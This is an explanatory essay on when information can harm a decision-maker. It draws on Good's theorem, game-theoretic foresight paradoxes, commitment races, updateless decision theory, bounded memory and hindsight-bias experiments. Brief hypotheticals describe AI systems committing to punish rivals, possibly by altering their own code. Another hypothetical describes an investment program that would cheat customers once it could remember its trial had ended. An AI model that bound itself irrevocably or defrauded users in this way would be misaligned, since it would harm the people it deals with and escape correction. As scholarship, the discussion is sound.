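Ann has the option of ignoring a signal, though she might not use it, whereas an agent that defers to someone else gives that option up. Neth describes an AI assistant, Rob, that is 90% sure its owner Alice would like a certain hotel. Booking it without asking has an expected value of 40. Rob can also defer to Alice, which means asking her and doing whatever she says. If there is a 2% chance that her answer doesn't reflect what she really wants, deferring has an expected value of about 39.7. Hearing her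 answer and then choosing freely would be worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring is worse because Rob can't ignore her answer.

### Other exceptions to Good's theorem

The theorem can fail for reasons other than doubt about updating. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists several of the theorem's other assumptions, along with the philosophers and economists who showed what happens without them. Some of the exceptions involve other people's responses to what an agent knows. The exceptions below can arise for a single agent that has no doubt about how it will update.

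Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, drops the assumption that rational agents maximise expected utility. Its agents can give extra weight to bad outcomes, including being misled by evidence. Ahmed and Salow illustrate the problem with a lottery over the numbers 1 to 100. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of the same people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Suppose they can first learn whether the number drawn is above 11. If it is, the two options in each pair pay the same. If it is 11 or lower, both pairs become the same choice, between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Someone who chooses consistently at that point will go against their original preference in one of the pairs, so in that pair they would rather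 not find out.

Bradley and Steele drop the assumption of precise probabilities in an example with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss decides which urn your marble will come from. A bet on black wins 3 units or loses 1. Before you learn which urn was chosen, the chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1. Once you learn it, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value anything from −1 to 3. An agent that judges each option by its lowest expected value will then refuse the bet and get 0. It would therefore pay almost 1 unit not to learn which urn was chosen.

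Bradley and Steele compare such an agent to a committee. One member thinks that all the black marbles are in X, and another thinks that they are all in Y. Each would want to learn which urn it is if they could then decide alone. But each knows that the committee will disagree and refuse the bet. As in Ann's case, the old option is still available, but the agent foresees not taking it. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it to.

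Ignoring information can be the best policy for agents with imprecise probabilities. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) treats ignoring an observation as an update rule that leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. It gives conditions under which an agent that wants to limit its worst expected loss should plan to ignore what it observes rather than conditionalize on it.

**Findings that don't overlap.** Good assumes that the agent will learn exactly one of several findings that rule each other out. Ahmed and Salow's counterexample is a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. You can see where the hand is only to within one position, so if it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, which makes you 67% confident that the position is even. A glance will mislead you in this way wherever the hand is. Suppose a bet on odd and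 a bet on even each cost 60 cents and pay $1 if they win. Without looking, you would buy neither. If you look, you will always buy the wrong one and lose 60 cents.

You would avoid this if you could tell exactly what you had learned, because only a hand at 53 produces that evidence. Some philosophers think people can always tell what their evidence is, so they would reject this description of the case. Ahmed and Salow reply that Good's theorem would then depend on a controversial claim about perception. Pettigrew reports that the theorem also holds when some possible findings overlap, provided that in each overlapping pair one finding implies the other. The clock case doesn't meet that condition either.

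**Looking makes no difference to the world.** The simplest exception is a crime novel that you will enjoy less if you know who did it. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives others, in which looking doesn't change the fact you learn but the decision to look still matters. In one, you may take a black box or a white one, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining, which has no bearing on what the boxes contain. If a reliable predictor expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected you not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you will conclude that she probably expected it and take the black box, which by your present beliefs is worth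 only 50 cents.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take with no evidence about either, and put $1 in that one. Someone who saw her do it hands you a note saying which box has the money, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. You will get the dollar if you leave the note unread, but if you read it, you will take the box it names, which has an expected value of 90 cents. To ignore the note after reading it, you would have to take the box you would have taken without it, and you may no longer be able to tell which one that was.

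## Knowledge that weakens an agent against others

Ann refused to look at a coin because she might react badly to it. Even an agent that is sure to react perfectly can have a reason not to learn something, if others will know that it has learned it. A standard example is Chicken, in which you and a rival speed towards each other and each must either go straight or swerve. In each cell below, the first number is your payoff and the second is your rival's.

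| | Rival goes straight | Rival swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **You go straight** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **You swerve** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

You do best to go straight if your rival swerves and to swerve if he goes straight. If neither of you can tell what the other will do, and he goes straight with probability $q$, your expected payoff is $4(1-q)$ from going straight and $3-2q$ from swerving. These are equal when $q=\tfrac12$, so if each driver goes straight half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each expects a payoff of 2.

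Suppose you have a device that shows you what your rival has decided. If he doesn't know about it, he will go on choosing as before, and you can pick the better reply each time. You will get 4 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2.5, which is half a unit more than you would get without the device. But if he knows about it, he will decide to go straight, because he knows you will see that and swerve. He will get 4 and you will get 1, which is one less than without it.

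In the second case, swerving is the right choice once you know that your rival is going straight, so you haven't made a mistake. Good's theorem doesn't apply because having the device changes what your rival does. You would lose in the same way without the device if you could work out his decision just by thinking about him, and he knew that you would.

### Playing against someone who can predict you

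In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, the political scientist Steven Brams considers the 78 distinct games in which two players each have two strategies and strictly rank the four outcomes. In six of them, including Chicken, a player who can foresee the other's choice ends up with an inferior outcome while the other gets the best one, but only if the other player knows about the foresight. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly says that God would lose a game of Chicken.

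Even imperfect foresight can weaken a player. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) calculates how accurate a predictor must be to change the other player's choice. Suppose your rival predicts your move correctly with probability $p$ and makes the best reply to his prediction. Going straight is worth $4p$ to you, and swerving is worth $p + 3(1-p) = 3-2p$, so going straight is your better choice if he is right more than half the time. He then gets 1 when he is right and 0 when he is wrong, which is at most half of what he could expect if he couldn't predict you. If a crash were worth −10 to you instead of 0, going straight would be better only if he were right more than 13 times in 16.

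A known ability to predict the other player's choice can also help both players. Brams and Kilgour find eight games in which it does, and argue that the Cuban missile crisis was one of them, rather than the game of Chicken many analysts have thought it was. In their account, the Soviet Union most wanted to keep its missiles in Cuba and face only a blockade, but the United States preferred an air strike if the missiles stayed. The Soviet Union did better to withdraw because it expected the Americans to predict its choice. In this account, foresight did not weaken the United States as it would a player in Chicken, because the best American reply to defiance was to attack rather than give way.

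Brams thinks the paradox can be resolved if the players can move again after their first choices. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that it cannot be resolved in normal games, where each player chooses once.

Another remedy is for the agent to make sure it can't get the information. Suppose two people each demand a share of $10, and get what they demand only if the total is $10 or less. If the second person sees that the first has demanded $9, the best she can do is ask for $1. He can't force her down this way if he knows she won't see his demand. Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, ran an experiment on a game of this kind in which the second player could commit in advance to not seeing the demand. People learned to make this commitment only after substantial time, which suggests that its advantage isn't obvious even to those who stand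 to gain from it.

### Commitment races

A driver in Chicken can throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver will see it. The first to do this gets a payoff of 4, if the other driver can still swerve. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that such situations can push agents into making commitments before they have thought enough. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats.

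The outcome of a race to commit depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from the chronological order of events. An agent that has not yet thought about its rival can still commit without giving way. Once it works out that the rival is committed, its best choice is to give way. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, while it knows little, and leave the other to respond, even though both would benefit from first learning more about the world and each other.

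If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo gives a less obvious example, in which two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they have $10 million to divide, and one has no use for more than $5 million. The Nash solution gives each $5 million, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the other system about $6.7 million. Each may then regard what the other considers a fair request as bullying, which both have committed to punish.

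One objection is that a capable agent would see the danger and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit sooner than they otherwise would, when they may be less wise than they will be later. Another objection is that damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AI system might do so by altering its own code. He says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is big.

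*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from 2025, argues that agents don't have to hurry. The main deadline is the moment an agent reads or simulates another agent's commitment, and until then it can think for as long as it likes about which commitment to make. This would remove much of the danger if an agent could think about bargaining without learning about its rivals, but thinking about the incentives in a game already gives it some idea of what the other player will do. For example, it may work out that any sensible rival would commit early, which is much of what it was trying not to learn.

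### Choosing a policy before learning

Some decision theorists think the problem comes from letting new knowledge change the standard by which an agent chooses. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best by its starting beliefs and follows it whatever it learns. The policy specifies an action for each thing the agent might learn, and the agent may have to follow it even after new knowledge makes another policy look better. Savage's shopper also plans in advance, but the shopper's plan would still look best after the tasting.

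*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) illustrates the difference between ordinary and updateless agents with a bet on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks you for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 1000 - \tfrac12 \cdot 100 = 450$ dollars in expectation. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $100. Before the toss, an ordinary agent would like to commit to paying, but if it hasn't, it will refuse after seeing heads. An updateless agent pays even if it made no commitment.

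The stranger can replace the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An ordinary agent that expects this bet, and can't commit in advance to paying, has a reason not to compute the digit. An updateless agent can compute it safely, because the answer won't change what it does when the stranger asks for the money.

In Chicken, an updateless agent could adopt the policy of going straight whatever it learns about its rival. A rival who knows this and can still choose will swerve, so learning about him doesn't hurt the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who devised a related decision theory, objected when Soto described updateless agents as scared of information. He argued that updatelessness protects an agent from being harmed by information, and that "you should never need to remain ignorant of anything".

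Yudkowsky recommends going straight only some of the time. Suppose he and another person can split $10 only if they agree on the shares, and he thinks $5 each is fair. If the other person insists on $6, he will agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then averages slightly less than $5, so demanding $6 is worse for them than accepting the fair split. The equivalent policy in Chicken is to swerve slightly less than three-quarters of the time against a driver who has committed to going straight. That driver averages slightly less than the 3 that each would get if both swerved. If he has committed anyway, the policy lowers your own average from 1, which you would get by always swerving, to about 0.75.

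A policy like this deters only rivals who respond to it. A rival with a different idea of fairness might have its own policy of punishing anyone who holds out for $5. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he doesn't know how to resolve a structural difficulty in the problem.

Philosophers also disagree about whether following such a policy is rational when it fails. In a similar case that Derek Parfit discussed in 1984, a man with a bomb enslaves the only other person on an island by threatening to blow them both up. The slave can escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since the man then gains nothing by making them. But if the man forgets this and makes one more threat, ignoring it will kill them both. Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore that threat. Someone who believes in updateless choice would say both are rational.

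### Deciding too early what to ignore

Soto objects that an updateless agent still has to decide which facts may affect its actions, and may have to do so before it knows enough. Suppose a fraction $r$ of the drivers you might meet can read your policy and will make the best reply to it. The rest have already thrown out their steering wheels and will go straight whatever you do. If you always go straight, you will average $4r$. If you give way to anyone who goes straight, you will get 1 every time, because the drivers who can read your policy will go straight too. Always going straight is therefore better if $r$ is above 1/4.

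An agent that guesses that $r$ is 1/2 will commit to going straight and expect to average 2. If $r$ is actually 1/10, it will average only 0.4 and would do better by giving way. It could avoid this mistake by studying other drivers before choosing a policy. But if it gives way whenever it finds that most of them have committed, they have a reason to commit before it looks.

Soto argues that even if an agent learns everything before choosing which facts to use, as a defender of free disposal would propose, it still needs a procedure for choosing. A rival can exploit a procedure that depends on what the agent has learned, and any other procedure commits the agent in advance, based on what it knew at the time. Soto accepts Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent can learn new facts and plan to act on many of them, but he worries that agents with different starting beliefs will make different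 plans, some of which will clash.

This does not show that learning is usually dangerous. Soto thinks that most deliberation is probably safe, and that agents may be able to recognise large areas of knowledge that are safe to explore. An agent that knew exactly when it would need a fact could also plan to compute it, use it and forget it. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he could not bind himself to that decision.

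### Not ignoring, and not being believed

This kind of harm can arise even when the information isn't about the rival. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler discusses an example from the economist Martin Osborne, retold here with an investor and a manager. The manager can choose a steady project or one of two gambles. If the investor puts money in, the steady project pays 2 to each of them. Each gamble pays the manager 3 in one state of the market and 0 in the other, and pays the investor nothing. If the investor stays out, he gets 1, and the manager's payoffs fall by at least half.

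When neither the manager nor the investor knows the state of the market, a gamble is worth only 1.5 to the manager, so she chooses the steady project. The investor puts his money in, and both get 2. If she learns the state of the market and the investor knows that she has, he stays out, because she can pick the winning gamble every time. She then gets at most 1.5, which is less than she got without knowing.

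In this example, the manager may be unable to ignore what she knows about the market, or the investor may not believe that she will ignore it. Only the first problem is a failure to disregard a result. Suppose she sincerely promises to choose the steady project and would keep her word, but the investor doesn't trust her and stays out. She loses by having the information even though she can disregard it. If she keeps her promise after he has stayed out, she gets at most 1, and she has lost the chance to choose the steady project with his money in it.

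In a game of chicken, a driver who always swerves when she sees her rival going straight can't ignore what she sees. But this weakness won't hurt her if her rival believes that she never swerves, because he will then swerve himself.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to suppose nobody else finds out what the agent has learned. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that examples where knowledge hurts a player usually compare two different games, because the other players' knowledge changes too. He proves that if both situations are part of one larger game, and only one player's information improves, that player can't be worse off at equilibrium. The secret device in Chicken fits this result, since it was worth half a unit. Ann's problem would remain even if nobody else knew about the coin, because it comes from how she might react.

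The remedies also differ. A contract that forbids the gambles could solve the manager's problem without changing how she thinks. A driver who loses her nerve needs some way to hold herself to her policy, and her rival needs to know she has it. For programs that can read each other's code, the two problems are harder to separate, because a program can show that it will ignore a fact only if its code does ignore it.

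## Limited memory and attention

An agent may be unable to ignore a result even if no rival is watching and it would react to the result perfectly. To ignore a result, the agent has to remember its earlier choice, work out that the new result is worse, and return to the earlier choice. These steps are themselves computation, and a bounded agent may lack the memory or attention for them.

For example, an agent might have one memory slot, which holds a plan worth 6. It runs a search that uses no resources and returns a plan that looks worth 8 but is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2. If the search overwrites the old plan with the new one, the agent's expected value falls from 6 to 5, so it would have done better not to search.

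A second slot doesn't help by itself. An agent that takes the new plan at face value will prefer it to the old one and still expect 5. If the agent also knows the odds, it will keep the old plan and get 6. Now suppose it can pay $c$ for a test that shows what the new plan is really worth. Half the time it will use the new plan, and half the time it will go back to the old one, so it expects

$$\tfrac12\cdot 8+\tfrac12\cdot 6-c = 7-c.$$

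The test is worth running if the agent gives up less than 1 unit of value to run it. If the agent had only one slot, the test would be useless, because an agent that found its new plan was worth 2 would have no other plan to use.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

Halpern and Pass bring the cost of thinking into decision theory by having the agent choose a program, which takes an input $t$ and returns an action. The state of the world, $s$, determines what each action is worth. It also determines whatever the agent doesn't know about its programs, such as how long they will run. Write $\mathcal{O}(M,s,t)$ for the action that program $M$ returns and $\mathcal{C}(M,s,t)$ for its complexity. Complexity is a number that can stand for running time, memory use, the size of the program or the difficulty of finding it. The agent picks the program with the highest expected utility:

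$$\sum_{s,t}\Pr(s,t)\;u\big(s,\,t,\,\mathcal{O}(M,s,t),\,\mathcal{C}(M,s,t)\big).$$

Utility depends on a program's complexity as well as on the action it chooses, so a quick program that is usually right can beat a slow one that is always right.

Halpern and Pass use this framework to explain why first impressions matter. Suppose an agent has to guess which of two equally likely claims is true, and can read a series of independent signals first. Each signal is right 70% of the time and takes effort worth 2 cents to read, and a correct guess pays $1. If the agent has to decide in advance how many signals to read, it should read five. It will then be right 84% of the time and make about 74 cents on average after subtracting the effort, slightly more than it would make from three signals or seven. Signals after the fifth have no effect on its guess, however many there are.

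Limited attention can also lead people with similar beliefs to opposite conclusions. Suppose two jurors each stop listening once they favour one side by the equivalent of two items of evidence. At the start, one leans towards innocence by the equivalent of one item, and the other leans towards guilt by the same amount. The first item of evidence favours innocence and the next two favour guilt. The first juror stops after one item and votes to acquit, while the second is undecided after one item and votes to convict after three.

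Halpern and Pass also apply the framework to status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what one has. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than newly hired professors did. Someone who is fairly happy with a plan can reasonably decide that comparing the others isn't worth the effort. In some cases the bias was stronger when there were more alternatives. The framework can reproduce this if a longer list makes even a few of the plans on it harder to examine. Options then lack free disposal, because adding bad plans to the list can stop an agent from finding a good one.

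These examples show that the effort of thinking could produce such biases, but they don't establish that it does so in people. The economists who studied the Harvard plans suggested several explanations, only one of which was the effort of comparing plans.

### Whether help with computing can hurt

The value of computational information is what an agent gains, on average, by learning something before it chooses a program. Write $q$ for what it learns and $u_M$ for the utility of running program $M$. The value is

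$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{M}\,\mathbb{E}_q[u_M]\Big]-\sup_{M}\,\mathbb{E}[u_M].$$

The supremum, $\sup$, replaces the maximum in Good's formula because an infinite set of programs may have no best one. In the bet on whether a number below about a trillion is prime, a right answer pays 10 and passing pays 1. If the number is as likely to be prime as not, learning a fast and reliable test is worth close to 9. If the number is drawn at random, the test is worth very little, because "not prime" is nearly always right.

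This value cannot be negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. Whatever the agent learns, it can still run the program it would have run anyway, at the same cost. The argument assumes that the agent chooses its program after the information arrives and that choosing has no cost. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, acknowledge this in their version for games, where running a program has a cost but working out which one is best does not. They consider this suitable for players experienced enough to know how the programs behave. If an agent instead had to review its programs after each new fact, at a cost of one unit, a fact that improved its choice by only half a unit would leave it half a unit worse off.

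Halpern and Pass also consider an agent whose utility falls with the computation it uses to interpret what it hears. Suppose it will win 100 if it guesses a number between 1 and 100. An informant will tell it the number, but only if it can factor the product of two large primes. If computation didn't reduce the agent's utility, the conversation would be worth 99. If factoring reduces its utility too much, the conversation is worth nothing or almost nothing, but not less than zero, because the agent can decline to try.

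In this framework, an agent ignores a result by not processing it, which uses no resources. But an agent that has already processed the result cannot remove its influence this way.

### Remembering only a conclusion

Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studies an agent that reads every signal but can't store them all. The world is in one of two equally likely states, high or low, and each signal points to the true one with probability $\rho$. After any signal, there is a small chance that the agent will have to guess the state. Its memory can be in only $N$ conditions, which Wilson numbers from 1, the most confident of low, to $N$, the most confident of high. When a signal arrives, the agent picks its next number using only that signal and its current number.

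If the agent expects a long series of signals, its best rule is to start in the middle of its ordered memory states, move up one after a high signal and move down one after a low signal. Once it reaches either end, it ignores nearly all contrary evidence. Its guesses are best at the ends, where it is best informed, so it has a reason to stay there. But if it never left, reaching an end would be less informative, because a few early signals could permanently determine its guess.

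As the expected number of signals grows, the agent's chance of guessing correctly approaches

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\right)^{N-1}}.$$

With signals that are right 70% of the time, an agent with three memory conditions can be right about 84% of the time, and one with five about 97%. An agent with unlimited memory would approach certainty. If the agent with three conditions never left an end condition after reaching it, its first signal would determine its final answer, and it would be right only 70% of the time.

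The agent with three conditions therefore ignores most contrary evidence when it is only 84% confident. It can reach that confidence after a single signal, even though one signal justifies only 70%. It can't tell whether it has just arrived at the end or has been moving back and forth for years, so it holds the same belief in both cases.

The order of the evidence then matters. Wilson imagines two people with five memory conditions who read four studies on whether capital punishment deters crime. One starts at 2, doubting that it does, and the other at 4, inclined to think it does. The first and last studies suggest that it doesn't, and the middle two suggest that it does. The first person drops to 1, while the second drops to 3 and then climbs to 5, and each will probably stay there. Both end up more convinced of their original view, even though the evidence is evenly balanced. Wilson offers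 this as an explanation for a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies and both became surer of their views. The model assumes that people expect to gather evidence for a very long time before they have to decide. Over a long enough series, the latest evidence matters more than the earliest.

An agent like this also can't undo the effect of evidence that turns out to be worthless. Suppose it has five memory conditions, starts at 3 and receives two high signals, which take it to 5. A third signal arrives and leaves it there. The agent then learns that the first signal was fake. If the third signal was low, it should now be at 3, because the remaining high and low signals cancel out. If the third was high, it should stay at 5. The agent remembers only its current condition, not the third signal, so it doesn't know which correction to make,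 even though it is willing to make one.

A small memory can be enough for some tasks. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) simulated a choice between a safe action that pays 0 and a risky one that pays 1 or −1, depending on conditions that change about once in a thousand rounds. An agent that always knew the conditions would average 0.5 a round. A simple program with five memory states averaged more than 0.4, and one with two averaged more than 0.15. Because the conditions can change, these programs need to abandon a conclusion more readily than Wilson's agent does.

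### Forgetting the plan

An agent has imperfect recall if it learns something and later forgets it. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, show that such an agent can have trouble keeping to a good plan. In one of their examples, retold here with a coin, the agent sees how the coin lands and can stop and collect 2. If it goes on, it forgets the coin and has to call heads or tails, with these payoffs:

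| | Calls heads | Calls tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin landed heads** | 3 | −6 |
| **Coin landed tails** | −2 | 4 |

Suppose an agent sees how a coin lands, then either stops or goes on. If it goes on, it forgets the outcome and has to call it. The best plan is to stop after heads, and to go on after tails and call tails, which earns 3 on average. But once the agent sees heads, it would rather go on and call heads, because that earns 3 and stopping earns only 2. If it goes on and then forgets that it changed its plan, it will call tails and lose 6. If it remembers the change, it can work out that the coin landed heads, so it hasn't really forgotten the outcome. Halpern and Pass (2016) conclude in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* that a model has to specify whether the agent remembers its own plan.

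They also change the payoffs so that a right call always wins 3 and a wrong one always loses 6. The agent can then average 2.5 by picking a side in advance. If the coin lands on that side, the agent goes on and calls it; otherwise it stops and takes 2. This works only if the agent remembers which side it picked. If it doesn't, it does better to stop every time. So a plan made in advance, such as Ann's rule for betting on the second flip, protects an agent only if the agent can remember it.

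Bad memory can even make it harmful to reconsider a plan. Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is a driver who needs to take the second exit from a highway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit is worth 0, and missing both is worth 1. The exits look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Before he sets out, his best plan is to turn off at each exit with probability 1/3, which is worth about 1.33. When he comes to an exit, he realises it may be the second, and turning off looks better than it did. The only plan he would not want to revise at an exit is to turn off with probability 5/9, which is worth only about 1.19.

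The driver learns nothing on the road that he didn't expect to learn, so he would do better to stick to his first plan. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that he should, but they don't claim to have resolved the paradox. They show that the paradox disappears if the driver assumes he will turn off with probability 1/3 at any other exit, whatever he does at this one. Turning off and going on then look equally good, so he has no reason to change his plan.

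### Room for what doesn't matter

Attention is limited when an agent can process only so much before it has to choose. An agent usually has to read a result to find out that it is irrelevant, and by then the result has taken up some of that capacity. Suppose an agent can read only five items before guessing which of two claims is true, and that each genuine signal is right 70% of the time. If two of the items are advertisements, the agent will have read only three signals, even if it recognises the advertisements immediately and gives them no weight. It will then be right 78% of the time instead of 84%.

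The advertisements don't bias such an agent, but it hasn't disregarded them in the strict sense, because without them it would sometimes have guessed differently. It could avoid the loss if it could recognize an advertisement from the subject line with almost no effort. How freely an agent can disregard irrelevant results therefore depends on how much effort it needs to sort them.

A fixed limit on reasoning also makes an agent's conclusions depend on where it starts. Lipman describes an agent that can work out B from A, and C from B, but runs out of time before reaching C if it starts from A. Having B in memory would help this agent, but it would lose that help if something useless took B's place. A related problem for language models is that older entries in the context can interfere with the recall of newer ones.

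### What more memory would have to hold

A defender of free disposal can reply that these problems come from too little memory. The agent with one slot needs another slot, and the driver needs a notepad. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such aids by assumption. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) compare how well players do with and without perfect recall. A player with perfect recall remembers every action they took and every situation they faced, to the extent they could distinguish it from others. Under some weak standards of good play, perfect recall can leave a single player worse off. One such standard requires only that the player couldn't do better by changing what they do at a single decision point. Berker and colleagues regard this result as a flaw in the standards, because a single player "can always choose to ignore information".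 They show how to strengthen the standards so that perfect recall no longer makes a single player worse off.

When an agent deals with others, more memory can hurt everyone involved. Berker and colleagues describe an investment program that offers a free trial and can't remember whether the trial is over. It behaves honestly throughout, because cheating during the trial would end the deal before it had any money to take. With perfect recall, it would wait until the trial ended and then steal the customer's money. The customer would expect this and turn down the offer, leaving both worse off. The loss comes from how the other side responds, as it does with the manager and the investor.

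The reply is sound for a single agent if its memory holds the right things. Wilson's agent could undo the effect of a fake signal if it had kept the whole series. A computer can store a million two-valued signals in about 125 kilobytes, so storage is no obstacle in a problem that simple. Storage is harder in larger problems, and Halpern and Pass think that perfect recall would generally take far too much memory for software agents. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out that designers sometimes make programs forget on purpose. The best poker programs have discarded unimportant details of earlier play to make the game small enough to analyse.

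A designer who can add only some memory must decide what the agent should remember. Berker and colleagues prove that finding the best choice is NP-hard, even with one player and even if the designer can look up the best strategy for any given memory. The designer may therefore use the extra memory on details that turn out not to matter.

An agent may be unable to disregard a result even if it has a complete record of what happened. Suppose it learns at step 900 that a result from step 100 was false. It has to know which later conclusions relied on that result, and it may have to redo hundreds of steps without it. If the result also changed how the agent weighs its options, the agent has to recover how it weighed them before. A program can save a complete copy of itself before computing a result and run that copy again later, but a person cannot.

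## What people cannot set aside

People can't save a copy of themselves before they learn something, so researchers compare two randomly assigned groups instead. One group learns something and has to answer a question as if it hadn't, while the other answers without learning it. If people can disregard what they learned, the two groups will give the same answers on average. In most of these experiments the average answers differ, though sometimes only slightly.

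### Known outcomes

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students also read a sentence that named one outcome as the true one. Students who read only the account gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, which used both true and false outcomes, students who had read the reported outcome rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

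It can be reasonable to raise an estimate after learning the outcome, because the result of a war is some evidence of how strong each side was. Fischhoff therefore told 80 other students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average, so the instruction made little or no difference.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who knew no outcome rated its importance at 4.3 out of 7, and those who read of a British victory rated it at 5.8. Students who had to ignore the victory thought they would have seen its importance anyway. Fischhoff's simplest explanation is that people immediately combine an outcome with everything else they know about the event, so they have no separate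 item to leave out.

People also misremember what they used to think. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, participants in a related study estimated the chances of various events. Months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had. Someone who wants to return to an earlier opinion may therefore need a written record of it.

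Attempts to repeat the experiment in which students had to ignore the outcome have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider medium-sized. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. Hundreds of papers have studied hindsight bias in other ways, so the failures are not a good reason to think it doesn't exist, but its size depends on the people and the materials.

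Some hindsight bias may be a side effect of useful learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study in which people estimated quantities and then learned the true values. They remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, but they also became better at estimating new quantities of the same kind. A person who completely restored their old state of mind would lose that improvement, at least while answering.

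### Paying people to ignore what they know

Participants in a psychology experiment may not try very hard to ignore information, so Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, gave them a financial reason to do it. 51 business students read reports on eight companies and predicted each company's earnings per share for 1980. Two groups of nine students later read the same reports with the actual earnings included, then traded an asset that paid out the average prediction of the original 51 students. To value it correctly, the traders had to work out what people who didn't know the earnings would have predicted.

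Camerer and his colleagues measured the bias with a number $w$:

$$\text{estimate} = w \cdot (\text{actual earnings}) + (1-w)\cdot(\text{uninformed prediction}).$$

For example, if the first group predicted $3 and the company earned $4, a trader who guessed that the first group had predicted $3.40 would have a $w$ of 0.4. A trader who completely disregarded the actual earnings would have a $w$ of 0. Prices in both markets settled at levels that implied a $w$ between 0 and 1, so the traders had partly ignored what they knew.

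Another 32 students made the same estimates without trading, and earned $1 for each one that was within 10% of the right answer. Thirteen of them also learned the right answer after each guess, but they were no less biased than the rest. Bias in the trading groups was about half as large, though the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. One reason for the reduction seems to be that the less biased traders had a rough idea that they were less biased and traded slightly more often. The experiment had no unpaid group, so it shows that the bias persists when people are paid, but not whether payment affects it.

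This "curse of knowledge" can cost people money even when nobody else responds to what they know. In bargaining, for example, if only one person knows how much there is to divide, that person does best to make the same offer whatever the amount. Camerer and colleagues cite experiments in which people offered more when there was more to divide.

The curse of knowledge has held up less well in a simpler test, where people who know where an object is predict where someone with a false belief will look for it. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven large experiments and estimated the effect at less than half its original size. *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (2021) found both hindsight bias and false-belief errors across the lifespan, but people who made more of one error did not tend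 to make more of the other. This counts against the idea that both errors come from a single general weakness at ignoring information.

### What a person needs to correct a judgment

In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what has to happen for someone to remove an unwanted influence. They called such influences mental contamination, which occurs when unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing gives a person an unwanted judgment, feeling or behaviour.

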